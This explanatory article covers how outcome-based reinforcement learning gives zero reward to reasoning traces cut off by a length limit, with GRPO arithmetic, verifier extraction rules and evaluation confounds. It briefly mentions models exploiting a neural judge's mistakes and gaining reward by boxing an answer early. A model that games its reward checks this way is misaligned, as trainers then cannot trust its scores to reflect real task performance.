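# Zero reward for truncated reasoning traces in outcome-based reinforcement learning

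## Training a model on final answers under a length limit

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before answering. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the score often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Each attempt also has a maximum length, and in many training runs an attempt that reaches it without an answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

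Giving zero reward to truncated reasoning traces affects what a model learns, because the model can raise its score by finishing sooner as well as by reasoning better. For some researchers this has been an unwanted side effect of saving computation, while others use it deliberately to make models less long-winded. Most of the public evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on mathematics and code, so it may not apply to much larger models or other kinds of tasks.

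### The trace, the answer and the verifier

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. A response ends when the model produces an end marker or when the software stops the model.

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. It might write that 333 of the numbers are multiples of 3, 199 are multiples of 5 and 66 are multiples of both. Adding 333 and 199 and subtracting 66 gives 466, the count of numbers divisible by at least one of the two. That total still includes the 66 shared multiples, and subtracting them leaves 400. This working is the reasoning trace, and the 400 stated after it is the final answer.

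The trace could also be much longer if the model tested the method on the numbers up to 30, started again with a different grouping, or recounted the multiples of 15. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how such habits emerged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. During training, its responses grew steadily longer, with more checking and more alternative approaches, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

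DeepSeek's main reward was an outcome reward, a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, usually 1 or 0. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. A program called the verifier extracts the answer and checks it. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could find it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight covered format, mainly whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge reasoning problems because models in large-scale training tend to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

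Rule-based checking has trouble with answers that can be written in many ways. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoided this by rewriting its problems to have whole-number answers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

The verifier does not score the trace, so a response that gets all three counts right but stops at 466 scores 0, while one that guesses 400 after one line scores 1.

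### One training step

Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training infrastructure from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls it the most widely adopted algorithm for this kind of training.

A step starts with a batch of problems. The model writes several responses to each one, and the responses to one problem form a group. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses per step. The verifier then gives each response a reward, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group. For response *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*, the advantage is

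$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose 4 of 16 responses to the counting problem end in the correct answer, 400. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the other twelve has an advantage of about −0.58.

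The algorithm now adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of every token in the four correct responses, given the preceding text, and lower the probability of every token in the other twelve. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so if the model counted the multiples of 3 correctly but went wrong in the last line, the algorithm lowers the probability of the good steps along with the bad one. The hope is that over many groups the good steps appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, so that the errors in credit average out.

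GRPO also limits how far one update can go. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding a change once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 20% either way. In the DAPO team's example, a token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012. Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The DAPO team dropped that penalty. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) also dropped it in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, and found that the penalty held back performance late in training.

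If all 16 responses are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group gives no update. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The DAPO team discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong responses. He and colleagues also filter out groups with identical rewards.

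Advantages are computed relative to the group, so when only two scores are possible, their exact values don't matter. DAPO, for example, scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, but the group's mean and spread change along with the rewards, so the advantages stay the same. Adding a third score, such as one for unfinished responses, does change the advantages.

Two further details of the calculation are in dispute, and both bear on how hard a bad score presses on a long response.

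Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards increases the advantage of a rare success. If a single response out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards problems on which nearly all responses score alike, and mentions a proposal to drop the division. Dropping it would give less weight to a rare success on a hard problem, which is arguably a valuable signal.

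Another choice is how to average the loss over tokens. Original GRPO averages within each response first and then across responses, so a token in an 8,000-token response has one sixteenth the weight of a token in a 500-token response. DAPO reports that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, and that this averaging penalized them too weakly. Both DAPO and the Skywork system give every token equal weight instead.

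### Why every run has a length limit

Nothing in the procedure so far guarantees that a response will end. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning under a loose format rule, kept adding garbled text after its answer and never properly stopped, while its reward stayed flat. The team switched to a stricter format that required the end marker right after the answer. A length limit caps the number of tokens in a response during training. Without one, a single such response could hold up a run indefinitely.

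Responses that do end can still take a lot of time and computation. Writing them takes up most of the time in a training step, 63 to 87% in three production workloads that Qin and colleagues measured and about 70% in *RollPacker* (2025), which profiled a 14-billion-parameter model with a 16,000-token limit. The model has to write its tokens one after another, whereas the update can process the finished text in parallel. The computation needed for a response also grows faster than its length. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) note in *Budget Internalization* that it can grow with the square of the length, and they give saving computation as the usual reason for a limit.

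Memory is a separate constraint. While a model writes, the hardware stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache. Qin and colleagues report that the cache for one response may grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs out, the system evicts some half-written responses and later has to recompute their stored results. Running fewer responses at once reduces this risk but leaves much of the hardware idle early in the step. Group sampling makes the problem worse because, if one response to a problem is long, the other fifteen in its group tend to be long too.

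Long responses also slow training because, in its standard form, the update cannot begin until every response in the batch is complete. Processors that finish their share early sit idle until the slowest response ends. Qin and colleagues observed response lengths from a few hundred to 96,000 tokens, and in one workload the last few very long groups of responses accounted for nearly half of the generation time.

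Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, calculated how much of this waste better scheduling could recover. A step takes at least as long as its longest response, and at least as long as the total work divided by the number of machines. In all their workloads the longest response set the higher minimum, and typical steps finished within about 1% of it. A scheduler with perfect advance knowledge of every response's length finished within 0.2% of the ordinary one. When the longest response is the limit, a step can be shortened only by generating that response faster or stopping it early.

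A length limit stops a response once it reaches a fixed number of tokens. In the one workload where Gholipour and colleagues describe such a limit, a set of competition mathematics problems capped at about 8,000 tokens, the 99th percentile of response length equaled the cap and was only 1.6 times the median. In a workload without that clipping, it was about 37 times the median. Shorter limits can also save training time. In one training run, He and colleagues used a limit of 8,000 tokens instead of 16,000 for the first 540 steps, which saved about 100 hours over 1,000 steps.

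Some systems also continue training without waiting for the slowest responses to finish. The model then learns partly from responses that an older version of itself wrote, and Qin and colleagues warn that short responses are overrepresented in the early batches because they finish first. This approach may therefore introduce its own length bias.

### Long traces and the limit

A length limit is a harmless safeguard when almost no response reaches it, but long reasoning traces are more likely to reach it. *THINKPRUNE* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that shortens reasoning by deliberately lowering the limit. It reported response lengths for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. Under a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model used an average of 5,560 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 15,484 on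 the 2024 AIME. Responses from QwQ-32B, a model about twenty times larger, were not much shorter, averaging 4,289 and 13,822 tokens.

With averages like these, a limit that looks generous cuts off many responses. Zavidnyi and colleagues measured the cut-off rate, the share of responses that hit the limit, for Qwen3.5-4B before any further training. They used AIME problems, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

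| Length limit (tokens) | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| 8k | 95% | 67% | 82% |
| 16k | 67% | 17% | 71% |
| 32k | 33% | 0.5% | 52% |
| 64k | 7% | 0% | 45% |

These rates are for test problems, and training sets usually contain easier ones. Even so, about 40% of responses hit the 8,000-token limit when He and colleagues began training a 7-billion-parameter model. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit below 8,192 tokens, and its truncation rate started at about 10% and fell quickly during training.

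DeepSeek limited DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and to 65,536 after that. Both response length and accuracy jumped at the change, so the old limit had probably been holding the model back. But in the Ring-Zero experiments, responses under a 32,000-token limit were nearly twice as long as those under a 16,000-token limit and earned little extra reward.

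A trainer who picks an affordable limit should expect some responses, perhaps many, to be cut off. Suppose the limit falls in the middle of the counting problem, just after the trace has reached 466 and noted that the shared multiples still have to be subtracted. The reasoning is sound and one subtraction short of the answer, but the verifier has no final answer to check. Trainers have handled such responses in four ways: giving them zero, the same as a wrong answer; giving them a negative score, such as the −0.5 in *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely; leaving them out of the training signal, so that they produce no update; or having the software close the trace, force the model to answer immediately, and score that answer.

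## How a cut-off response comes to score zero

Zero is the simplest of these four treatments, and a trainer can arrive at it without writing any rule about length. Hou and colleagues define the reward for a response *Y* to a problem *q*, under a length limit of *L* tokens, roughly as follows:

$$R(Y, q; L) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{clip}(Y, L) \text{ contains an extractable, correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

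clip(*Y*, *L*) is the first *L* tokens of the response. Apart from the clipping, this is the correctness reward from DeepSeek-R1. It has no term for length and no setting to tune. The counting response that breaks off just after 466 scores zero under the "otherwise" case. So does a response that would have stated 400 within ten tokens after the limit, because clipping removes those tokens before the verifier runs.

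Length therefore affects the reward only when a response exceeds the token limit, *L*. A correct answer completed at token τ scores 1 if τ ≤ *L* and 0 if τ > *L*. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, correct responses of 500 and 3,900 tokens both score 1, while one that would need 4,100 is cut off and scores 0.

### What the extractor accepts

The formula does not specify what counts as an extractable answer. In verl, the open training library that Hou and colleagues used, the default scoring routine, "naive", converts the response's tokens to text, drops special tokens such as the end marker, and passes the text to a scoring function along with the reference answer. It does not check whether the response ended, so by default a cut-off response scores zero only if the scoring function finds no correct answer in the truncated text.

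Suppose the model calculates 400, boxes it, and starts a recount to check, but reaches the length limit just after writing 333. The extraction rule determines whether this response scores 1 or 0.

| Extraction rule | Trace stops at 466 | Trace boxes 400, then stops at 333 |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the text after the tag that closes the reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Take the last boxed answer anywhere | 0 | 1 |
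| Take the last number anywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Give zero to any response that reaches the limit | 0 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the model can protect its reward by boxing an answer early, even if it then runs on to the limit. Rules that require a closing tag or an end marker also require the model to finish its reasoning in time. Under the third rule, the score depends partly on chance, since the recount would have scored 1 if the limit had fallen just after it got back to 400. For grade-school problems, XTuner, another training library, has a strict mode that requires four hash signs before the answer and a flexible mode that takes the last number it finds.

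Some of these effects look accidental. The verifier in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* searches only the last 300 characters of a response for the word "Answer" followed by a colon. According to a comment in the code, this is for efficiency. But it also means that an answer stated early in a long, unfinished trace earns nothing, while one stated just before the cut still counts.

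A strict extractor can also reject correct answers. In *IS IT RL OR DATA?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems that involve filtering and transforming a range of whole numbers and reporting one integer. His first extractor required an exact answer line and rejected common variants, such as the same line in bold. It marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong across 49,600 sampled responses. He replaced it with a rule that looks for an answer line, then a boxed answer, then the last integer anywhere in the response, and extraction failures fell from 37.1% to 0.9%.

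The last of those steps would find a number in almost any unfinished trace. Chaudhry therefore scores every response that reaches the length limit as zero, whatever it contains. Prime Intellect has a setting for the same purpose and turns it on in an example configuration for its training library.

A rule that explicitly gives cut-off responses zero also applies when the model answers correctly but then fails to stop. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. His first version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning did not train the model to produce the end marker, and the cut-off rate on his validation problems rose to 36%. He restarted those runs with the marker included in training.

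A zero score has an effect only if the response stays in the training update. Chaudhry used the TRL library, which has an option to exclude cut-off responses. TRL's *grpo trainer* reference page recommends the option for stability, but it is off by default, and Chaudhry left it off.

### Scores below a wrong answer

Some reward schemes score an unfinished response below a wrong answer. In nano-verl's *GSM8K Example*, a recipe for grade-school mathematics problems, a correct answer scores 1, an incorrect one 0.1 and no answer 0. The code in nano-verl's *Recipe* for DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows as a response nears the length limit. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* sets the full penalty at 1. Since DAPO gives −1 for a wrong answer, a response that reaches the limit with no answer would score −2.

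Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TOWARDS FLASH THINKING VIA DECOUPLED ADVANTAGE POLICY OPTIMIZATION*, give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response that exceeds the limit, before a separate adjustment for the length of correct responses. They treat overlong responses as the more severe failure because about 10% of their model's outputs in early experiments were abnormally long and full of repetition. The penalty is reasonable for a response stuck in a loop, but less so when the limit interrupts sound reasoning, which also receives −1.

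The lower score also changes the advantages of the other responses. An example without the length adjustment is a group of 16 responses, of which 2 are correct, 8 are wrong and 6 are cut off.

| Score for a cut-off | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| −1 | 1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |

When cut-offs score −1, the group's mean falls below zero, so the eight wrong answers are better than average and the update makes them more likely. This happens whenever a group has more cut-offs than correct answers, even if no response is correct. For example, a group of 12 wrong answers and 4 cut-offs gives no update if all 16 score zero, but if the cut-offs score −1, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.58. The update then favors guessing when the model can't solve the problem.

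Tan and colleagues warn that this side effect can push updates in the wrong direction and lower accuracy. To prevent this, they clip the advantages after computing them, so that wrong answers never have a positive advantage and correct answers never have a negative one. Wrong answers in the groups above then produce no update, but cut-off responses keep their negative advantage, so training still favors wrong answers over unfinished ones.

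### Endings and timeouts

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a similar problem with simulated robots and games. An episode, or one run of an agent through its task, can end because of an event in the task, such as a walking robot falling over, or because it reaches the trainer's time limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the correct treatment of a timeout depends on whether the time limit is part of the task.

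If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. Otherwise it has to act the same way in two situations that differ only in the time left. In one test problem, a car is stuck behind a slow queue and must reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking succeeds 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. An agent given the remaining time learned to adapt its risks to the time and distance left. An agent without it could learn only a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

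If a time limit is only a training convenience, reaching it is no evidence that the agent was doing badly. Pardo and colleagues say that treating such a timeout as a real ending is a common mistake, because it ignores the rewards the agent could still have earned. Their correction adds an estimate of those future rewards, calculated from the state the agent was in when time ran out. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

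By that standard, giving a cut-off response zero reward treats a timeout as a real ending. The model would probably earn the point if it could continue the trace that stops at 466. Standard GRPO can't apply the correction directly, because it compares each response's reward with the group average and doesn't learn to estimate the value of an unfinished response. Zero is the right reward if the model will face the same limit in use, since an unfinished response is worthless to the user. It is a mistake if the limit exists only to save computation during training, because the model then learns to meet a limit that won't apply later.

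A language model usually gets no signal that the limit is near, but Pardo and colleagues point out that when a time limit never varies, knowing the elapsed time is enough. A model has its whole response so far as input, so in principle it can learn roughly where a fixed limit falls and finish before it. It has to learn this from scores alone, and if the trainer changes the limit partway through, as DeepSeek did, its estimate becomes outdated. A model that hasn't learned where the limit falls can still reduce its risk by writing less on every problem, including those where it was already well within the limit.

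During training, Hou and colleagues add an instruction to each problem that the output should be within *N* tokens, where *N* is the limit for that run, such as 2,000 or 4,000. The model still has to keep track of how many tokens it has used. The trained models often exceeded this limit on hard test problems, where the evaluation allowed 32,768 tokens.

### The same zero in evaluation

Researchers usually evaluate models under a length limit as well, and a cut-off response counts as wrong there too. A benchmark score then mixes two quantities:

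$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1 - \text{cut-off rate}) \times \text{accuracy on finished responses}$$

If one training method makes responses longer than another does, the limit lowers its score more, and the comparison partly reflects length.

Chaudhry encountered this problem when he compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. He set the limit at 4,352 tokens by taking the 99th-percentile length of the untrained model's correct responses, adding 25% and rounding up. But GRPO made the responses longer. On his 300 test problems, the limit cut off between 1.3% and 10.3% of the GRPO models' responses, depending on the training run, compared with at most 3.3% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. On 200 harder problems, with wider ranges and more steps than any in training, it cut off about 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' responses.

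Chaudhry rescored the results under extreme assumptions to find out how much cut-off responses could affect GRPO's lead over the other method. For the lower bound on that lead, he counted every cut-off response from the other method as correct and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong. For the upper bound, he did the reverse. He trained models with both methods on three sets of problems: easy ones, a mix of difficulties, and a curated set that the untrained model solved sometimes but not always.

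| Training problems | GRPO's lead on the test set (points) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.4 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Mixed | 9.2 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
| Curated | 10.9 | 7.8 | 18.4 |

For the curated set, the limit cut off 3.1% of the other method's responses, so counting them all as correct reduces GRPO's lead from 10.9 points to 7.8. GRPO still leads in every row. These bounds don't require guessing how the unfinished responses would have ended, which makes them convincing when cut-offs are rare. Chaudhry devised them after seeing the test results.

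On the harder problems, the bounds are too wide to show which method is more accurate. With mixed training problems, GRPO led by 3.5 points, but the limit cut off 47.5% of its responses and 12.2% of the other method's. The same arithmetic puts the true difference between about −9 and +51 points, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set. Dividing accuracy by the share of finished responses gives about 59% for GRPO and 31% for the other method, but this comparison isn't fair either, because the GRPO models probably finished the easier problems more often.

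Cut-offs also make GRPO runs harder to compare. On the harder set, the limit cut off 47.5% of responses from the models trained on mixed problems and 26.2% from those trained on easy problems. The models trained on mixed problems scored 3 points lower, but the difference in cut-offs is large enough to account for all of that, so the lower score may not mean that mixed training generalizes worse.

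A more direct check is to rerun the evaluation with a higher limit. Chaudhry did this for the models trained on the curated set, doubling the limit to 8,704 tokens without retraining them. GRPO's lead grew from 10.9 to 15.0 points on the test set and from 3.0 to 11.5 on the harder one. The original limit had hidden most of GRPO's advantage on the harder problems, and the doubled limit still cut off 11 to 31% of its responses there.

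## How the zero becomes pressure to write less

The product that complicates evaluation, the share of responses that finish times the accuracy on finished responses, is also the quantity that training increases. He and colleagues derive it from the definition of expected reward. For a problem *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a response ends within the length limit, and *a*(*x*) the probability that such a finished response is correct. A finished response earns 1 with probability *a*(*x*) and a cut-off response earns 0, so the expected reward on the problem is

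$$p(x)\,a(x) + (1 - p(x)) \times 0 = p(x)\,a(x)$$

The average over all training problems is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,p(x)\,a(x)\,\right]$$

Training adjusts the model to raise *J*. The model can do this by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes, and a gain from either source counts the same.

Average reward can rise even as accuracy on finished responses falls. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 70% of those right, for an average reward of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. Training then shortens its reasoning, so that it finishes 95% of its responses but gets only 60% of those right. The average reward rises to 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. At that completion rate, accuracy on finished responses could fall to about 44% before the average reward dropped below its original 0.42.

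At the starting point in this example, raising the share of finished responses by one percentage point adds 0.70 points to the average reward, while raising accuracy by one point adds 0.60. Finishing more often is probably also easier to learn, because a model can skip a recount on almost any problem, while solving more problems may take a different idea each time.

### Cut-off rates during training

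He et al. observed this order of events when they trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. The first stage had a limit of 8,000 tokens, which about 40% of responses hit at the start. Over the first 100 steps, accuracy on finished responses dropped sharply, but the average reward rose, mainly because the share of responses cut off fell quickly. Accuracy on finished responses began to rise only after about step 100, and then only slightly.

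The published accuracy curve pools all problems, so it can drop even if the model reasons no worse. Suppose a model always finishes an easy problem and gets it right 90% of the time, but finishes a hard one only 20% of the time and is then right half the time. Its pooled accuracy on finished responses is 83%. If it learns to finish the hard problem 90% of the time, with no change in accuracy on either problem, the pooled figure falls to 71%. Some of the drop in the Skywork run may have come from the model finishing more hard problems.

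When He and colleagues left cut-off responses out of the update in a separate experiment, the cut-off rate rose, which is good evidence that the zero was driving it down. Without this result, the falling rate could be explained by rewards for correct responses alone, because correct responses tend to be shorter than wrong ones.

*PAEC* reports a similar fall, from about a tenth of responses to very few, in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, under a limit of 3,072 tokens. It describes the limit as an "implicit selection pressure" against very long responses.

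However, its reward added 0.05 to the outcome reward for any response that ended with a boxed answer, right or wrong. Even a bonus this small can have a large effect, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with no correct answers, seven boxed answers and one cut-off response, the cut-off response has an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong answer has +0.38, the same as if the bonus had been 1. The bonus could therefore account for some of the fall.

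Partial credit made a larger difference in a study of search. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They compared three rewards: 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise; partial credit for words shared with the reference answer; and the same partial credit with a minimum of 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer. They ran each with three random seeds. None of the rewards included a term for length.

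Both partial-credit rewards brought the cut-off rate down to about 1% in every run. Under exact match, 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% of responses still hit the limit at the end of training. The product *p*(*x*)*a*(*x*) suggests this is because the expected reward for finishing is only the average score of finished responses, and early in training the model matched the reference answer less than 5% of the time. With five responses per question, at least three-quarters of the groups would have had no exact match, so all their responses would have scored zero and produced no update. With partial credit, a finished wrong answer can score higher than a cut-off one, so the update can favor finishing long before the model is often right.

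The weak push toward finishing also showed up in the test results. On questions that need several linked facts, the exact-match models failed to complete 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for models trained with the other two rewards. The exact-match models scored lower overall mostly because they didn't finish. Among completed attempts with two searches, the most productive number for all three rewards, they scored highest.

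Jayadas and colleagues propose that the limit acts as an implicit length penalty, but note that their evidence is correlational. In every run, the cut-off rate and the share of responses without a valid answer rose and fell almost together, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. They didn't test whether the model already tended to make few searches before training. In the longest run, the word-overlap reward cut total tokens from 6,435 to 3,694 per response, mainly by halving the number of searches rather than by shortening the reasoning.

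A token limit may not push models to write less if truncated responses don't automatically receive zero reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes models trained on legal and financial tasks under a 5,000-token limit, with other language models as verifiers. Average response length grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses. The paper does not establish the cause, but one plausible reason is that a language model can give an unfinished answer partial credit, so reaching the limit reduces the reward only slightly.

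### Blame for every token

When an answer is wrong, the negative advantage at least penalizes the mistake along with the other tokens, but a cut-off response may contain no mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the signal misleading for this reason. In the counting problem, the trace that stops at 466 has three correct counts and a correct sum, and the update makes all of them less likely.

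Other responses in the group offset some of this damage. In a hypothetical group of 16 responses, 4 are correct, 6 are wrong and 6 are cut off. The advantages are again +1.73 for the 4 correct responses and −0.58 for the other 12. Adding up the advantages of all the responses that contain a given step shows roughly whether the update makes that step more or less likely.

| Step | Correct responses with it | Wrong | Cut off | Sum of advantages |
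|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the multiples of 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Counts the shared multiples correctly | 4 | 1 | 6 | +2.89 |
| Starts again with a different grouping | 1 | 1 | 6 | −2.31 |
| States a final answer | 4 | 6 | 0 | +3.46 |

The sum is only a rough guide, because a token's probability depends on everything before it and the same step appears in different contexts. Still, it suggests that training does not suppress sound steps if they also appear in correct responses. The penalty falls on whatever is more common in cut-off responses than in correct ones, such as restarts, second checks and repetition. The reward does not distinguish between the text that catches errors and the text that is wasted.

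The last row is more worrying because the update favors stating a final answer even though 6 of the 10 answers in the group are wrong. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the finished responses together gain what the cut-off ones lose.

How hard this presses on a long response depends on how the algorithm averages the loss. Leaving out the clipping, original GRPO minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

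where *n*ᵢ is the length of response *i* and ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The token-level loss in DAPO and the Skywork system divides once by the total number of tokens instead:

$$-\frac{1}{\sum_i n_i}\sum_{i}A_i\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

Original GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which dilutes the penalty most for cut-off responses because they are the longest possible. With the same negative advantage, each token in a response cut off at 8,000 tokens gets one-sixteenth of the penalty that each token in a 500-token wrong answer gets.

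| Loss | Push on each token, relative to the short wrong answer | Push on the whole response, relative to the short wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 1/16 | 1 |
| Token-level | 1 | 16 |

Under original GRPO, the pressure to write less comes more from rewarding short correct answers than from punishing cut-offs. In the group above, each token of a 500-token correct answer gets a push 48 times as strong as each token of an 8,000-token cut-off response. With a token-level loss, the push is only 3 times as strong. The Skywork run, in which cut-offs fell sharply, used a token-level loss.

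The same division reduces the penalty for long wrong answers that do finish. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may explain some of the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. The paper proposes removing both this division and the division by the standard deviation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this remedy makes the updates noisier.

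It isn't clear how much the bias matters in practice. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct ones alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging wrote longer wrong answers than right ones, but hard problems alone could cause that difference. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is small, because the contributions of right and wrong responses roughly balance within a step.

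### Does a wrong answer push the model to write more?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning inherently lengthens responses when the model is mostly wrong and shortens them when it is mostly right. If this held for cut-off responses, a zero reward for hitting the length limit would make the model write more.

Their main analysis concerns PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward as the response unfolds. In PPO, a setting called λ controls how far the surprise at the end of a response carries back to earlier tokens. With λ = 0.95, each step back shrinks it by 5%, so its total weight over a long response is about 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 tokens' worth. Averaging over a response of *T* tokens gives a loss of roughly

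$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where *R* is the final reward minus the predicted one. For a wrong answer *R* is negative and the loss is positive, and doubling the length halves it. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer wrong answers.

To test whether minimizing the loss makes responses longer, researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a limit of 20,000 tokens. The loss fell as the responses grew longer, which they call direct evidence that minimizing the loss causes the growth. But the formula divides by response length, so the loss would fall whenever responses got longer, whatever the cause. The algorithm also computes the loss after the responses are written, so an update can only change how likely the model is to write similar text again. A sounder version of the argument is that PPO penalizes each token of a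 long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so short wrong answers become rare faster.

The experiment also provides little evidence about cut-offs. Its PPO reward was −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer. The reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, so the model must have kept reaching an answer.

GRPO divides the loss by the length of the response, so the gradient from each token shrinks as the response gets longer, and that gradient is what changes the model. Fatemi and colleagues object to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that every token in GRPO carries the full advantage, so a longer response adds as much to the sum as the division takes away, and the loss formula for PPO doesn't apply. They are correct about the value of the loss, but the gradient from each token still depends on length.

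A different theorem, for GRPO, concerns the end marker. If a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its end marker reduces the loss, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. A positive advantage makes it more likely to stop. The proof assumes that the response has an end marker, so it doesn't cover cut-off responses, which have none. Their penalty falls only on tokens where the model kept going.

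Cut-off responses therefore have the opposite effect from finished wrong answers. In a group with no cut-offs, the advantages on the end markers add up to zero, so under a token-level loss the push toward stopping after right answers roughly cancels the push against stopping after wrong ones. In a group with at least one correct answer, each cut-off response tips the sum toward stopping. The lengthening effect may occur in models that finish with wrong answers, but it is no reason to expect that giving zero reward at the length limit will make responses longer.

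Their results show that responses can shrink even when a limit has little effect. After PPO training on eight problems from the MATH dataset, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response length on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The limit was 20,000 tokens, so cut-offs were probably uncommon on such problems. Shorter responses after training are therefore weak evidence of pressure from the limit unless the cut-off rate was substantial to begin with.

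### Tokens below the limit are free

The reward does not penalize length below the limit. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which deliberately gives truncated traces zero reward, presents this lack of a penalty as a simplification.

The limit can still affect responses that would have ended below it, because a model can't predict exactly how long a trace will run. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens, response lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,500 tokens, and 70% of finished responses are correct, whatever their length.

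| Average length aimed for (tokens) | Share that finishes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 50% | 0.350 |
| 6,500 | 84% | 0.589 |
| 5,000 | 98% | 0.684 |
| 3,500 | 99.9% | 0.699 |

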